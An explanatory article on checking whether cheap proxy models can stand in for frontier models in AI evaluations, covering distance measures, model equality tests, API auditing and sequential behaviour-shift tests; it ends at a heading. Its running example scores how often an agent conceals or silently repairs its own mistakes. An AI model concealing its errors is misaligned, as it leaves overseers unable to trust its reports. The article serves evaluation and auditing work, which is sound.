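# Validating cheap proxy models against frontier models in AI evaluations

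## What it means for a cheap model to stand in for a frontier model

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model prompts or tasks and score its responses to measure how it behaves. Some evaluations need many thousands of runs, which is expensive on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Researchers therefore often run a cheaper model and treat the results as if they came from the frontier model. The cheaper model is called the proxy model, or "surrogate" in some papers, and the model it stands in for is called the target model.

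Using a cheap model in place of a frontier model assumes that the two would give similar results. Researchers can check this by running both on a limited set of prompts and measuring how much the responses differ. Their conclusions depend on how they measured the difference and on what they want to score afterwards, and a few lines of algebra relate the measured difference to the score. Other fields, such as control theory, have the same problem. In *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) ask how well a control policy that is optimal in an approximate model performs in the true system, as when engineers design a robot's gait in a simulator.

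### Why evaluators use cheap models

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses, and one run is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2% of runs. After 100 independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.4 percentage points, or 70% of the true rate. Measuring the rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 runs.

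Long tasks and large populations increase the cost further. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, may read and write tens of thousands of tokens in one run. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers charge by the token. One run of a simulated society in which 1,000 people each act 100 times requires 100,000 calls to the model.

At list prices, a proxy can cost one eightieth as much per token as a frontier model. Anthropic's *Pricing*, as it stood in November 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2, a model for demanding reasoning and long agentic work, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume tasks such as classification, costs $0.10 and $0.50. The ratio is the same at OpenAI, where *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and an earlier price list had the small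 GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

Anthropic's page gives the example of a one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At list prices, those tokens cost $1.00 on Fable 5.2 and 1.25 cents on Haiku 5.5. An evaluation with 200 tasks and 100 runs of each, or 20,000 sessions, would then cost $20,000 on the frontier model and $250 on the budget model. A well-funded laboratory can pay $20,000 once, but repeating the evaluation under 50 variants of the instructions would cost $1 million on the frontier model and $12,500 on the budget model.

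The factor of 80 changes with hosting fees, prompt length and token use. Anthropic's half-price batch processing leaves the ratio unchanged, but its fee of $0.08 an hour for hosted agent sessions is the same for every model. With that fee, the 20,000 sessions cost $21,600 with the frontier model and $1,850 with the proxy, a ratio of about 12. Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens. Models also differ in how many tokens they use on a task. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per task on one professional-work benchmark was about 5% of Fable 5.2's, although the two models have identical list prices, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The estimate is OpenAI's own and compares different reasoning settings, but it suggests that list prices alone may not predict the cost of an evaluation. A proxy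 saves less money if it needs long reasoning to behave like the target.

### Two other meanings of "proxy"

People who train language models also use "proxy" in two other senses, and the evidence for those uses does not carry over to replacing one model with another in an evaluation. In work on pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, a proxy model is a small model that developers train on each candidate dataset to guess which dataset would suit a large model best. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used proxies of under 100 million parameters to rank 25 datasets for a model of 1.2 billion, and their scoring method put 80.8% of the pairs in the right order. A proxy metric is a statistic that takes little compute and forecasts a benchmark score. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026),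 in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, passed solutions from strong models through 18 other models and recorded statistics such as how highly each model ranked the next token of the solution. Rankings built from these statistics had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' scores on held-out benchmarks, against 0.36 for the usual measure of fit to generic text. Both uses depend on getting the order right. A tiny model may fail almost every problem and still indicate which dataset is better. Koh and colleagues found the raw accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model on a mathematics benchmark so noisy that it trended the wrong way, so they scored the model differently. When a proxy replaces the target in an evaluation, a good ranking is not enough, because the proxy's own responses become the data.

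### Measuring how far apart two models are

A model's output distribution is the probability it gives each possible response to a given prompt. Even a short paragraph has far too many possible versions to compare one by one, and evaluators seldom care about exact wording. They therefore apply a feature map, a rule that turns each response into something easier to compare. The feature may be a category such as "refuses", a numerical score, or an embedding, which is a vector that a text encoder assigns to a text so that similar texts tend to have nearby vectors. Evaluators then compare the two models' distributions over these features.

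Take an agent that discovers a mistake in its own earlier work. A judge sorts what the agent does next into four categories, and the two models have these probabilities:

| What the agent does | Target | Proxy | Target minus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the mistake | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| Repairs it without saying so | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Ignores it | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Conceals it | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

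Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, here ½ × (0.04 + 0.02 + 0 + 0.02) = 0.04. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026), a causal inference paper that relies on the same distances, also defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. In the table, the event with the largest difference is "reports the mistake".

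Unlike total variation, Wasserstein distance accounts for how different the categories are, so it requires a distance between individual outputs. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the four categories sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale of severity, turning the target's distribution into the proxy's means moving 0.02 of probability one step, from reporting to silent repair, and another 0.02 three steps, from reporting to concealment. The Wasserstein distance is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.08. If all 0.04 had moved to silent repair, the Wasserstein distance would have been 0.04, but total variation would not have changed.

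Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works from similarity. A kernel k is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. With X and X′ for independent responses from the target and Y and Y′ for independent responses from the proxy,

MMD² = average k(X, X′) + average k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average k(X, Y).

If responses from different models are on average as similar as responses from the same model, MMD is zero. The simplest kernel scores 1 for two responses in the same category and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in the table, 0.0024, and MMD is about 0.049. For richer outputs such as embeddings, which differences MMD can detect depends on the kernel. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and Jung and Kang state the condition in that form. Even with such a kernel, an MMD of zero guarantees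 only that the models' embeddings follow the same distribution, and the models may still differ in whatever the encoder discards.

All three distances have a common form, which Alfred Müller described in 1997 under the name integral probability metric. Fix a class F of score functions, each of which assigns a number to every output. The distance is the largest difference, over all scores f in F, between the average of f under one distribution and its average under the other:

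D(P, Q) = max over f in F of | average of f under P − average of f under Q |.

Strictly, D is a supremum rather than a maximum, since the largest value need not be attained. If F contains every score between 0 and 1, D is total variation. If F contains the scores that change by no more than one unit per unit of distance between outputs, D is the Wasserstein distance. If F contains the functions with norm at most 1 in the space that the kernel generates, D is MMD. Whoever chooses a distance therefore also chooses a set of scores for which the proxy will come with a guarantee.

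### From distance to score error

For total variation the guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Let p(c) be the target's probability of category c, q(c) the proxy's, and f(c) the score that category c receives, somewhere between 0 and 1. The gap between the target's average score and the proxy's is

Σ f(c) × [p(c) − q(c)].

To make this as large as possible, set f(c) to 1 wherever the target's probability is higher and to 0 everywhere else. What remains is the target's total surplus, the sum of p(c) − q(c) over the categories where the difference is positive. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the proxy has a surplus of exactly the same size on the other categories, and each surplus is half of Σ |p(c) − q(c)|. That half-sum is the total variation distance. The same argument with the models exchanged covers gaps in the proxy's favour. Hence, for every score between 0 and 1 that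 depends only on the features,

| target's average − proxy's average | ≤ total variation distance.

No smaller bound holds for all such scores, because the score in the proof reaches this one. For a score with another range, the bound is the distance times the width of the range. On a rating from 1 to 10, a distance of 0.04 means the averages can differ by at most 0.36 points.

The bound for Wasserstein distance W requires that the score change slowly. If moving an output by one unit of distance changes its score by at most L, the two averages differ by at most L × W. This is because moving an amount of probability m across a distance d changes the average by at most L × m × d, and W is the smallest total of m × d needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, average severity is 0.42 for the target and 0.50 for the proxy, a gap of 0.08, equal to the Wasserstein distance.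 The condition is restrictive because many evaluations end in a pass or a fail. On a continuous scale, a score with a cut-off jumps from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite L exists, and two models that are very close together can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

For MMD to limit the gap between the two models' average scores, the score must be smooth in the sense that the kernel defines. The gap is at most ‖f‖ × MMD, where ‖f‖ is the size of the score function in the kernel's space. This size tends to be small for scores that vary gently between outputs with high similarity, and large or infinite for other scores. Under the same-category kernel, ‖f‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A score of 1 for concealment and 0 for everything else has size 1, so the gap can be at most 0.049, and it is actually 0.02. For a realistic score over embeddings,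 evaluators seldom know ‖f‖, and without it they can't convert an MMD value into an error on the score.

### What a distance of 0.04 leaves open

In the four-category example, the proxy's average for any score between 0 and 1 is within 0.04 of the target's. That is accurate enough for many purposes but of little use for studying concealment. The proxy conceals its mistakes twice as often as the target, yet this is within the bound because the two rates, 0.04 and 0.02, differ by only 0.02. An evaluator who knew only the proxy's concealment rate and the total variation distance could conclude only that the target's rate is between 0 and 0.08.

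Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, attribute this weakness to the use of a single number for the worst case. The same allowance applies to a behaviour with a rate of 50% and to one with a rate of 1%, where it can exceed the rate itself. They replace the number with a curve that gives the highest possible average score under one distribution for each average under the other. In one of their examples, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.5 on a population whose three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10%. Developers then deploy it on a population where the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%, and its accuracy within each group stays the same. The total variation distance between the two populations is 0.3, which puts the new accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8. The curve narrows that range to between 0.29 and 0.71.

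The gain is larger at the extremes. For each of the four categories of agent behaviour, the target's probability is between 0.5 and about 1.06 times the proxy's. So any score that averages 0.04 on the proxy must average between 0.02 and about 0.042 on the target, which is much narrower than 0 to 0.08. Wasserstein distance has no counterpart to this refinement. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that for slowly changing scores the curve adds nothing to the single number.

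The table already gives the target's concealment rate, so nobody needs a bound on it. More generally, once researchers have sorted a sample of the target's responses into categories, they can compute any score on those categories directly. A bound helps only with scores that nobody has computed on the target, perhaps because scoring is expensive or because no one has thought of them yet.

Kulynych and Asoodeh tested such a use on one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, running it on different serving software and at reduced numerical precision. They started from the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests on the original software and, without scoring each variant's responses, estimated how far the rate could move. When only the software changed, the range was fairly narrow, within 5 percentage points of the original value on one of the three benchmarks. The ranges were wide when they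 reduced the precision. These were variants of one trained model, compared over whole responses, and a different, much smaller model will usually differ more from its target. The method also needs the probability that each version assigns to a given text. Developers of closed models often withhold these probabilities, so evaluators who compare a proxy with a closed target must usually work from samples and coarser features.

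### Prompts and features outside the bound

The bound holds for the prompts on which researchers measured the distance. If they drew those prompts at random from a larger collection, they can use standard statistics to extend the result to the average over that collection. They can't extend it to other kinds of prompts this way, because a proxy that matches its target on customer-service questions may behave quite differently on requests for dangerous information.

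Averaging over prompts can also hide a failure. Kulynych and Asoodeh treat each prompt and its response as one joint outcome, so the distance over a set of prompts is the mean of the distances on the individual prompts. A mean of 0.04 over 100 prompts could come from a distance of 0.04 on each prompt, or from perfect agreement on 96 and complete disagreement on four, which could be the ones that test for the dangerous behaviour. Comparing only overall rates is a weaker check still. If the target refuses request A and answers request B while the proxy does the reverse, both have a refusal rate of 50%, so the distance between their overall rates is 0 even though they disagree on both requests. That distance applies only to scores that ignore which prompt a response belongs to.

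The total variation distance does not limit how much the two models can differ on scores that the features do not determine. Suppose the proxy and the target matched exactly on the four categories, and the evaluators wanted to know whether the agent's reports of its mistakes were accurate. The target's reports might all be correct and the proxy's all wrong. The distance would then be 0 and the difference in accuracy would be 1, which is possible because accuracy was not among the features.

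Coarser features make the problem worse, even though they can reduce the distance. If the judge recorded only whether the agent dealt with the mistake, by reporting or repairing it, the target would have probabilities 0.90 and 0.10 and the proxy 0.88 and 0.12. The distance would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. Merging categories can never increase total variation, so a small distance is easy to get with crude features. Finer features reduce the problem but can increase the distance. If every distinct text is its own category, two models that phrase things differently have a distance close to 1, and a bound of 1 is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Free text is difficult because a useful feature map has to keep what matters for the score and discard the rest, and what matters changes with the score.

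### Self-distance

The example used known probabilities, but in practice evaluators estimate them from samples, and sampling noise produces a measured distance even when the underlying distributions are identical. The distance between two independent samples from the target is the target's self-distance. For the target in the example, the self-distance in total variation averages about 0.07 with 100 responses in each sample, about 0.02 with 1,000, and about 0.007 with 10,000.

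Any measured distance between proxy and target should be reported with the target's distance from itself. With 100 responses from each model, the measured distance in the example would average about 0.08, barely more than the target's self-distance of 0.07 and twice the true distance between the models. Subtracting the self-distance does not correct the error, because noise and real difference do not simply add up. It leaves 0.01, a quarter of the true distance. Collecting 1,000 responses from each model lowers the measured distance to roughly 0.05 and the self-distance to roughly 0.02, and the difference between the models starts to show.

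Evaluators need more samples when they compare more detailed features. Two samples of long texts from the same model may have no text in common, in which case the total variation distance measured over exact texts is 1, although the true distance is 0. Evaluators also need more samples when the two models differ greatly in rare behaviour. The error bound that Kulynych and Asoodeh prove for their estimated curve shrinks with the square root of the sample size but grows in proportion to the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities. The standard unbiased estimate of MMD² averages zero for two samples from the same model, but individual estimates scatter around zero, and evaluators need to know how widely.

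Self-distance also provides a scale for interpreting other distances. A Wasserstein distance of 0.3 between two sets of embeddings has no meaning by itself, because the unit depends on the encoder. It can be interpreted by comparing it with the target's self-distance on the same prompts, since 0.3 is close to a self-distance of 0.28 but ten times a self-distance of 0.03. The two samples of the target must have the same size, prompts and settings as the samples in the main comparison, and researchers should draw several pairs because a single self-distance is noisy. If the samples come from different servers or different weeks, the self-distance also includes changes in how the developer serves the model, which may make it a better baseline for an evaluation that will run for months.

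If the distance between proxy and target falls within the range of self-distances, the researchers have failed to tell the models apart with that many samples. With few enough samples, they would fail to tell almost any two models apart. To get evidence that the models are close, they need an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the models differ by more than a preset tolerance.

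## Model equality testing on the text of completions

The tests that auditors use to check commercial AI services start from the opposite assumption, that the two models are identical, and look for evidence against it. Many customers reach a model through an API, which sends their prompts to a provider's servers and returns text. They can't see what runs on those servers, and a provider could save money by serving a degraded version of the advertised model, such as a quantized one, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such substitutions. The test compares raw completions, so it needs no judge or scoring rule. The paper also uses it to measure distances between different models, which is close to comparing a proxy with its target.

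### How the test works

The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects completions from the API and from a reference, using the same sampling settings for both. If the developer has published the weights, the reference can be a copy of the model that the auditor runs. To find out whether an API has changed over time, the auditor can use the API's earlier completions as the reference. The null hypothesis is that the API and the reference have the same distribution over completions for every prompt.

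The test statistic estimates squared MMD from the similarity between pairs of completions. Gao and colleagues set this similarity to zero when the two completions come from different prompts. The statistic then averages the squared MMDs of the individual prompts, so opposite differences on two prompts can't cancel out.

The four-category example shows the arithmetic. With the exact-match kernel, the average similarity of two responses is the probability that they fall in the same category:

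- two responses from the target: 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.5368
- two responses from the proxy: 0.66² + 0.22² + 0.08² + 0.04² = 0.4920
- one response from each: 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.22 + 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.5132

Hence MMD² = 0.5368 + 0.4920 − 2 × 0.5132 = 0.0024. This equals the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, because Σp² + Σq² − 2Σpq = Σ(p − q)². *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses the same identity to train models to sample from a distribution that the prompt describes. *AgentProv* (2026) also bases a test for agents on it. The test offers two models several interchangeable tools, such as three email services, and sums the squared differences in how often the models choose each tool.

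Because of sampling noise, the auditor needs a threshold for the statistic, and a permutation test derives one from the data. The auditor pools the completions from both sources, shuffles their source labels, and recomputes the statistic. If the sources are identical, the real labelling is no more likely than a shuffled one to give a large value. The auditor might repeat this 1,000 times and reject the null hypothesis if fewer than 50 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, which limits the false alarm rate to about 5%.

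An auditor with plenty of reference completions can instead set the threshold to the reference's self-distance, measured by comparing fresh pairs of samples from it. Gao and colleagues did this for their main results. They also used the permutation test to repeat several experiments on two models and found similar power (the probability that a test detects a real difference).

### Comparing strings position by position

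Exact matching works for four categories but not for paragraphs, because the same paragraph rarely appears twice in a small sample. Gao and colleagues therefore used a kernel based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two completions have different tokens. In one set of tests on Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match kernel had a power of 4% to 5% against three kinds of alteration, while the Hamming kernel had a power of 79% to 100%.

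The Hamming kernel gains this power by ignoring which tokens occur together. Its MMD depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose one model writes "refuse politely" and "comply bluntly" equally often, and another writes "refuse bluntly" and "comply politely" equally often. The two models never produce the same completion, so their total variation distance is 1. Their Hamming MMD is 0, because each word is equally frequent at its position in both models.

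Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. An extra word at the start of a completion changes this distance only slightly, but it shifts every later token out of position for the Hamming kernel. In most of their comparisons, the Levenshtein kernel had much less power than the Hamming kernel.

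### Simulations with known alterations

In the main simulations, each test used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. The model had to continue each extract for up to 50 tokens. With 10 completions per prompt, or 250 from each source, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations, which were three levels of reduced precision and a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later. The median covers a wide range of results:

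| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Watermark | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

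The number after each Llama, Mistral, OLMo or Gemma model is its size in billions of weights. The test flagged the 8-bit versions of both 70B models every time, but it flagged the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B no more often than it flagged the unaltered model.

Collecting more completions can make up for low power. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B with its 8-bit version character by character, which is harder than comparing tokens, raising the number of completions per prompt from 10 to 50 increased the power from 0.30 to 0.96. If the target is expensive, an evaluator can collect the extra completions from the proxy alone, but this helps less. With 250 completions from one source and up to 10,000 from the other, the Hamming test's power rose only slightly.

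The test can also detect a little extra training. After Llama-3 8B was trained for 42 more steps at a low learning rate, the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even when the new training data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts.

### Distances between different models

Gao and colleagues then compared 13 models, including five from OpenAI. Because models split text into tokens differently, these comparisons used characters. With 250 completions from each model, the test had a power of 100% for every pair except some within Meta's Llama family.

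One of those pairs, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B, resembles a cheap proxy and its target because the models belong to the same generation and differ about ninefold in size. The test distinguished them in 53% or 75% of trials, depending on which model served as the reference. It distinguished the previous generation's pair, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B, in at least 98% of trials. Similar names are therefore weak evidence that a small model's completions resemble those of the larger model.

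The researchers also estimated the distances between models, using 100 completions per prompt. The squared Hamming MMD from Llama-3 8B was 0.03 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.04 to Phi-3 Mini and 0.04 to OLMo 7B. These values can't be compared with the 0.0024 in the four-category example, which comes from a different kernel. Models of the same family were generally closer together than models of the same size, though some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart. This is only a modest reason to look for a proxy in the target's own family, because the distances describe continuations of Wikipedia text.

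### The audit of commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models. They tested all four models on Wikipedia extracts, and the two smaller ones on programming tasks and chat instructions as well. Because 16-bit precision is common, they flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They also lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test on ten samples.

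Eleven endpoints failed the test, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon Bedrock. One set of prompts cost less than $1 even at the most expensive endpoint. On the Wikipedia task, the squared distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A customer who evaluated Llama-3 8B through Perplexity's endpoint was in effect using a proxy without knowing it.

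On the programming tasks, where the researchers could also measure accuracy, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship explained only about 39% of the variation (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart even though both failed nearly every task, so an evaluator interested only in accuracy would treat them as almost equal. For example, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B returned incorrect code and solved 6% of the tasks, while a 4-bit version of the same model returned nonsense and solved none.

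### Weak results against quantization

A year later, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same test much less reliable at detecting 8-bit versions of Llama models, again with 25 Wikipedia prompts and completions of up to 50 tokens. For smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 0.05. The test did better on larger models, but a provider could evade it by sending only some requests to the 8-bit version. When 20% of requests went to that version, the power dropped to about 0.05.

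The two sets of results are compatible. The 77.4% is a median over alterations that include 4-bit versions and watermarks, most of which are easier to detect than 8-bit versions. For 8-bit versions alone, Gao and colleagues report a power of 0.08 for Llama-3.1 8B and 1.00 for both 70B models, the same split between small and large models that Cai and colleagues found. Llama-3 8B, at 0.79, is the exception. The test's power depends on the pair of models and the sample size, so a median over other pairs is a poor predictor of the power for a new pair.

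Cai and colleagues also warn that deployments of the same model can differ widely, and they give the provider Together AI as an example. They cite the earlier audit for this, but every Together endpoint passed that audit. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) The failures at Perplexity and Amazon are better evidence for the warning, as is a simpler experiment by Cai and colleagues. They set models to always choose the most probable token, which should remove all randomness. Across 100 prompts, the services' outputs never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies of the models.

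Low power also limits what a passed test means. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of "shadow" APIs that claim to offer other companies' models, applied model equality testing to eight configurations and cautioned that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the service is faithful. The same caution applies to a proxy that passes, since the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B would have passed 92% of the time with 10 completions per prompt.

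### Tests that need more access

Later tests detect smaller differences or need fewer queries, and most require more than text. The rank-based uniformity test needs a reference model that reports log-probabilities, the logarithms of its token probabilities. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one response per prompt from the API and many from a reference model that they run locally. They score each response by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. They then compute the percentile of the API's response among the reference responses, which is 0.93 if it scores higher than 93 of 100. If the models are identical, the percentiles over many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test checks whether they are.

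Zhu and colleagues' test detected substitutions more often than the MMD test with the same number of API queries. Their method would suit a proxy whose weights are public, because the evaluator could run the proxy many times per prompt, use its log-probabilities, and buy only one response per prompt from the expensive target.

When an API returns log-probabilities, an auditor can compare them directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a permutation test on the log-probabilities of the response's first token. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, but Anthropic returned none.

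DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", requires the model's weights and a shared sampling seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. A common sampling method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce those random numbers and work out which token the model should have chosen. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when the provider ran the model correctly. For each mismatch, they record how far the total for the provider's token fell below the total for the expected one. They could identify a 4-bit version almost perfectly from 300 tokens. They report that detecting 8-bit versions, which the rank-based test could not do reliably, takes a few thousand tokens.

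The seed helps because an honest provider and the auditor run the same computation. A proxy and its target have different weights and may use different tokens, so a shared seed does not make their outputs match. The method can't verify closed models either, since it requires the weights.

Single-token fingerprints need much less access. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100 or a favourite colour, in four languages. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own bias. For the number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The survey took about 326,000 queries and cost $34.44.

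Bruckner compared the answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average information, in bits, that an answer gives about which model produced it when the two models are equally likely to be the source. Like total variation distance, it ranges from 0 to 1. In the four-category example it is about 0.003.

The median divergence between two halves of one model's answers, called the self-distance, was 0.140. It is large because each half had at most 15 answers per question. The median was 0.227 for the same model at two providers and 0.463 for two different models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. GPT-4 differed by 0.392 between OpenAI's servers and Microsoft's, so an evaluator who measures a proxy against one deployment of a target can't assume that the result holds for another.

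A model's favourite numbers identify it but don't show how it behaves on anything an evaluation would score. Bruckner's method also excludes models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, because reasoning before answering changes the distribution of answers.

### Why identity is the wrong hypothesis for a proxy

An auditor has reason to treat any difference as a fault, because the customer paid for a particular model. An evaluator who chooses a cheaper model already knows it is different, so they learn nothing new from rejecting the null hypothesis.

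String features make the mismatch worse, because they depend on differences in wording that don't affect the evaluation. Suppose the target reports its mistakes with "I made an error in step 3" and the proxy with "Step 3 contains an error". A judge would put both in the same category, but the sentences don't have the same word at any position. Conversely, "I have not deleted the backup" and "I have now deleted the backup" match at five of six positions, though the second could be reporting a serious failure. The MMD bound on score error is little help here, because under the Hamming kernel it applies only to scores that assign a number to each token at each position and add them up. A judge's verdict on whether an agent concealed its mistake does not have this form.

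An evaluator can choose better features. Gao and colleagues point out that the kernel could use whether each completion passes an automatic check, in which case the evaluator would be testing for a difference in accuracy. Even with suitable features, testing whether the two distributions are identical remains a problem, because the result depends on how many responses the evaluator collects and not on whether the difference is small enough for the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator applies the exact-match test to the four behaviour categories, where the total variation distance between the models is 0.04, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test would detect the difference less than 10% of the time with 100 responses from each model, a little under half the time with 1,000, and almost always with 5,000.

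Auditors also have to decide how large a difference matters. When Karvonen and colleagues ran one model with different software, its outputs shifted about as much as when they stored some of its intermediate results at reduced precision. They left the user to decide whether such a shift matters, and suggested setting the limit by making a deliberate change the user would accept, measuring its effect, and flagging only larger deviations.

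## Behaviour-shift auditing with a set tolerance

An auditor who can say in advance how much change is acceptable can build that limit into the test. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. It is meant for developers who keep training a model and want to know whether its behaviour has changed in unrelated areas, and for regulators who want to check that a model on the market still behaves like the one that passed inspection. The test needs only the models' text output.

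Behaviour-shift auditing compares scores instead of wording. A behaviour function takes a prompt and a response and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating or a measure of translation quality. This function is a feature map with a single numerical feature. Richter and colleagues pool the scores from all prompts, so a rise on one prompt can cancel a fall on another, which can't happen in model equality testing.

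### A bet that the models differ

The test keeps a running total, the "wealth" of an imaginary gambler who bets that the two models' scores differ. The wealth starts at 1. For each prompt, the auditor does the following:

1. Send the prompt to both models and score the responses. Call the baseline model's score b and the other model's score b′.
2. Feed each score to a small neural network φ that has seen only the scores from earlier prompts. Its output lies between −q and q, for some q below ½. Training pushes the output up for scores typical of the baseline and down for scores typical of the other model.
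3. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate, stop and report a change. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.
5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and take the next prompt.

Suppose the behaviour function scores a toxic response 1 and any other response 0. The baseline is toxic on 2% of prompts and the new model on 20%. The network has learned to output 0.2 for a score of 0 and −0.2 for a score of 1, and the tolerance is zero. The wealth then grows by 40% on a prompt where only the new model is toxic, shrinks by 40% where only the baseline is, and otherwise stays the same. If the two models' outcomes are independent, the wealth rises on 19.6% of prompts and falls on 1.6%. It therefore grows by about 6% per prompt on average and passes 20 after roughly 50 prompts.

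If the models have the same distribution of scores, the factor in step 3 averages exactly 1, whatever the network has learned, because the network was fixed before the new scores arrived. The expected wealth therefore stays at 1. Even if the auditor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the average wealth at stopping can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of audits reached 20, those audits alone would push the average above 1, so at most 5% of audits of an unchanged model ever raise an alarm. This result is Ville's inequality. It covers the whole run, so the auditor can check the wealth after every prompt and decide whether to continue.

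Ordinary tests do not allow this. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial that is inconclusive after 100 participants. If the investigators recruit more people and test again, they raise the chance of a false positive, because the test was valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand. Richter and colleagues repeated an ordinary two-sample test after every batch of 25 prompts, on three models that had not changed. The ordinary test gave four false alarms in 72 runs, and the betting test gave one. Those counts are too small to prove much, so the mathematical guarantee is the better reason to prefer the betting test.

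### What the tolerance does

Dividing by exp(ε) on every prompt changes the null hypothesis, which becomes that the distance between the models is at most ε. The distance is the largest difference in average output that any permitted network can find, an integral probability metric with the permitted networks as its class of score functions. If the distance is at most ε, the factor in step 3 averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the limit on false alarms holds for every pair of models within the tolerance.

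An evaluator can't read an ε of 0.05 as an error of five points on the score, because ε is a tolerance on a distance that depends on the network's outputs. In the toxicity example, the rates differ by 18 percentage points, but the network's two outputs are 0.4 apart, so the distance is only 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072. In general, the distance is at most 2q times the total variation distance.

The fee also increases the number of prompts needed. With ε = 0.04, the example needs about 170 prompts instead of 50. With ε = 0.065, the true distance of 0.072 is still beyond the tolerance, but the gambler tends to go broke because gains and losses compound. For example, a 40% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves 84% of the stake. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any difference beyond the tolerance, provided that the network's bets grow fast enough. When the true distance is just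 above the tolerance, as it is here, there may be no permitted network that meets this condition.

### Results on toxicity and translation

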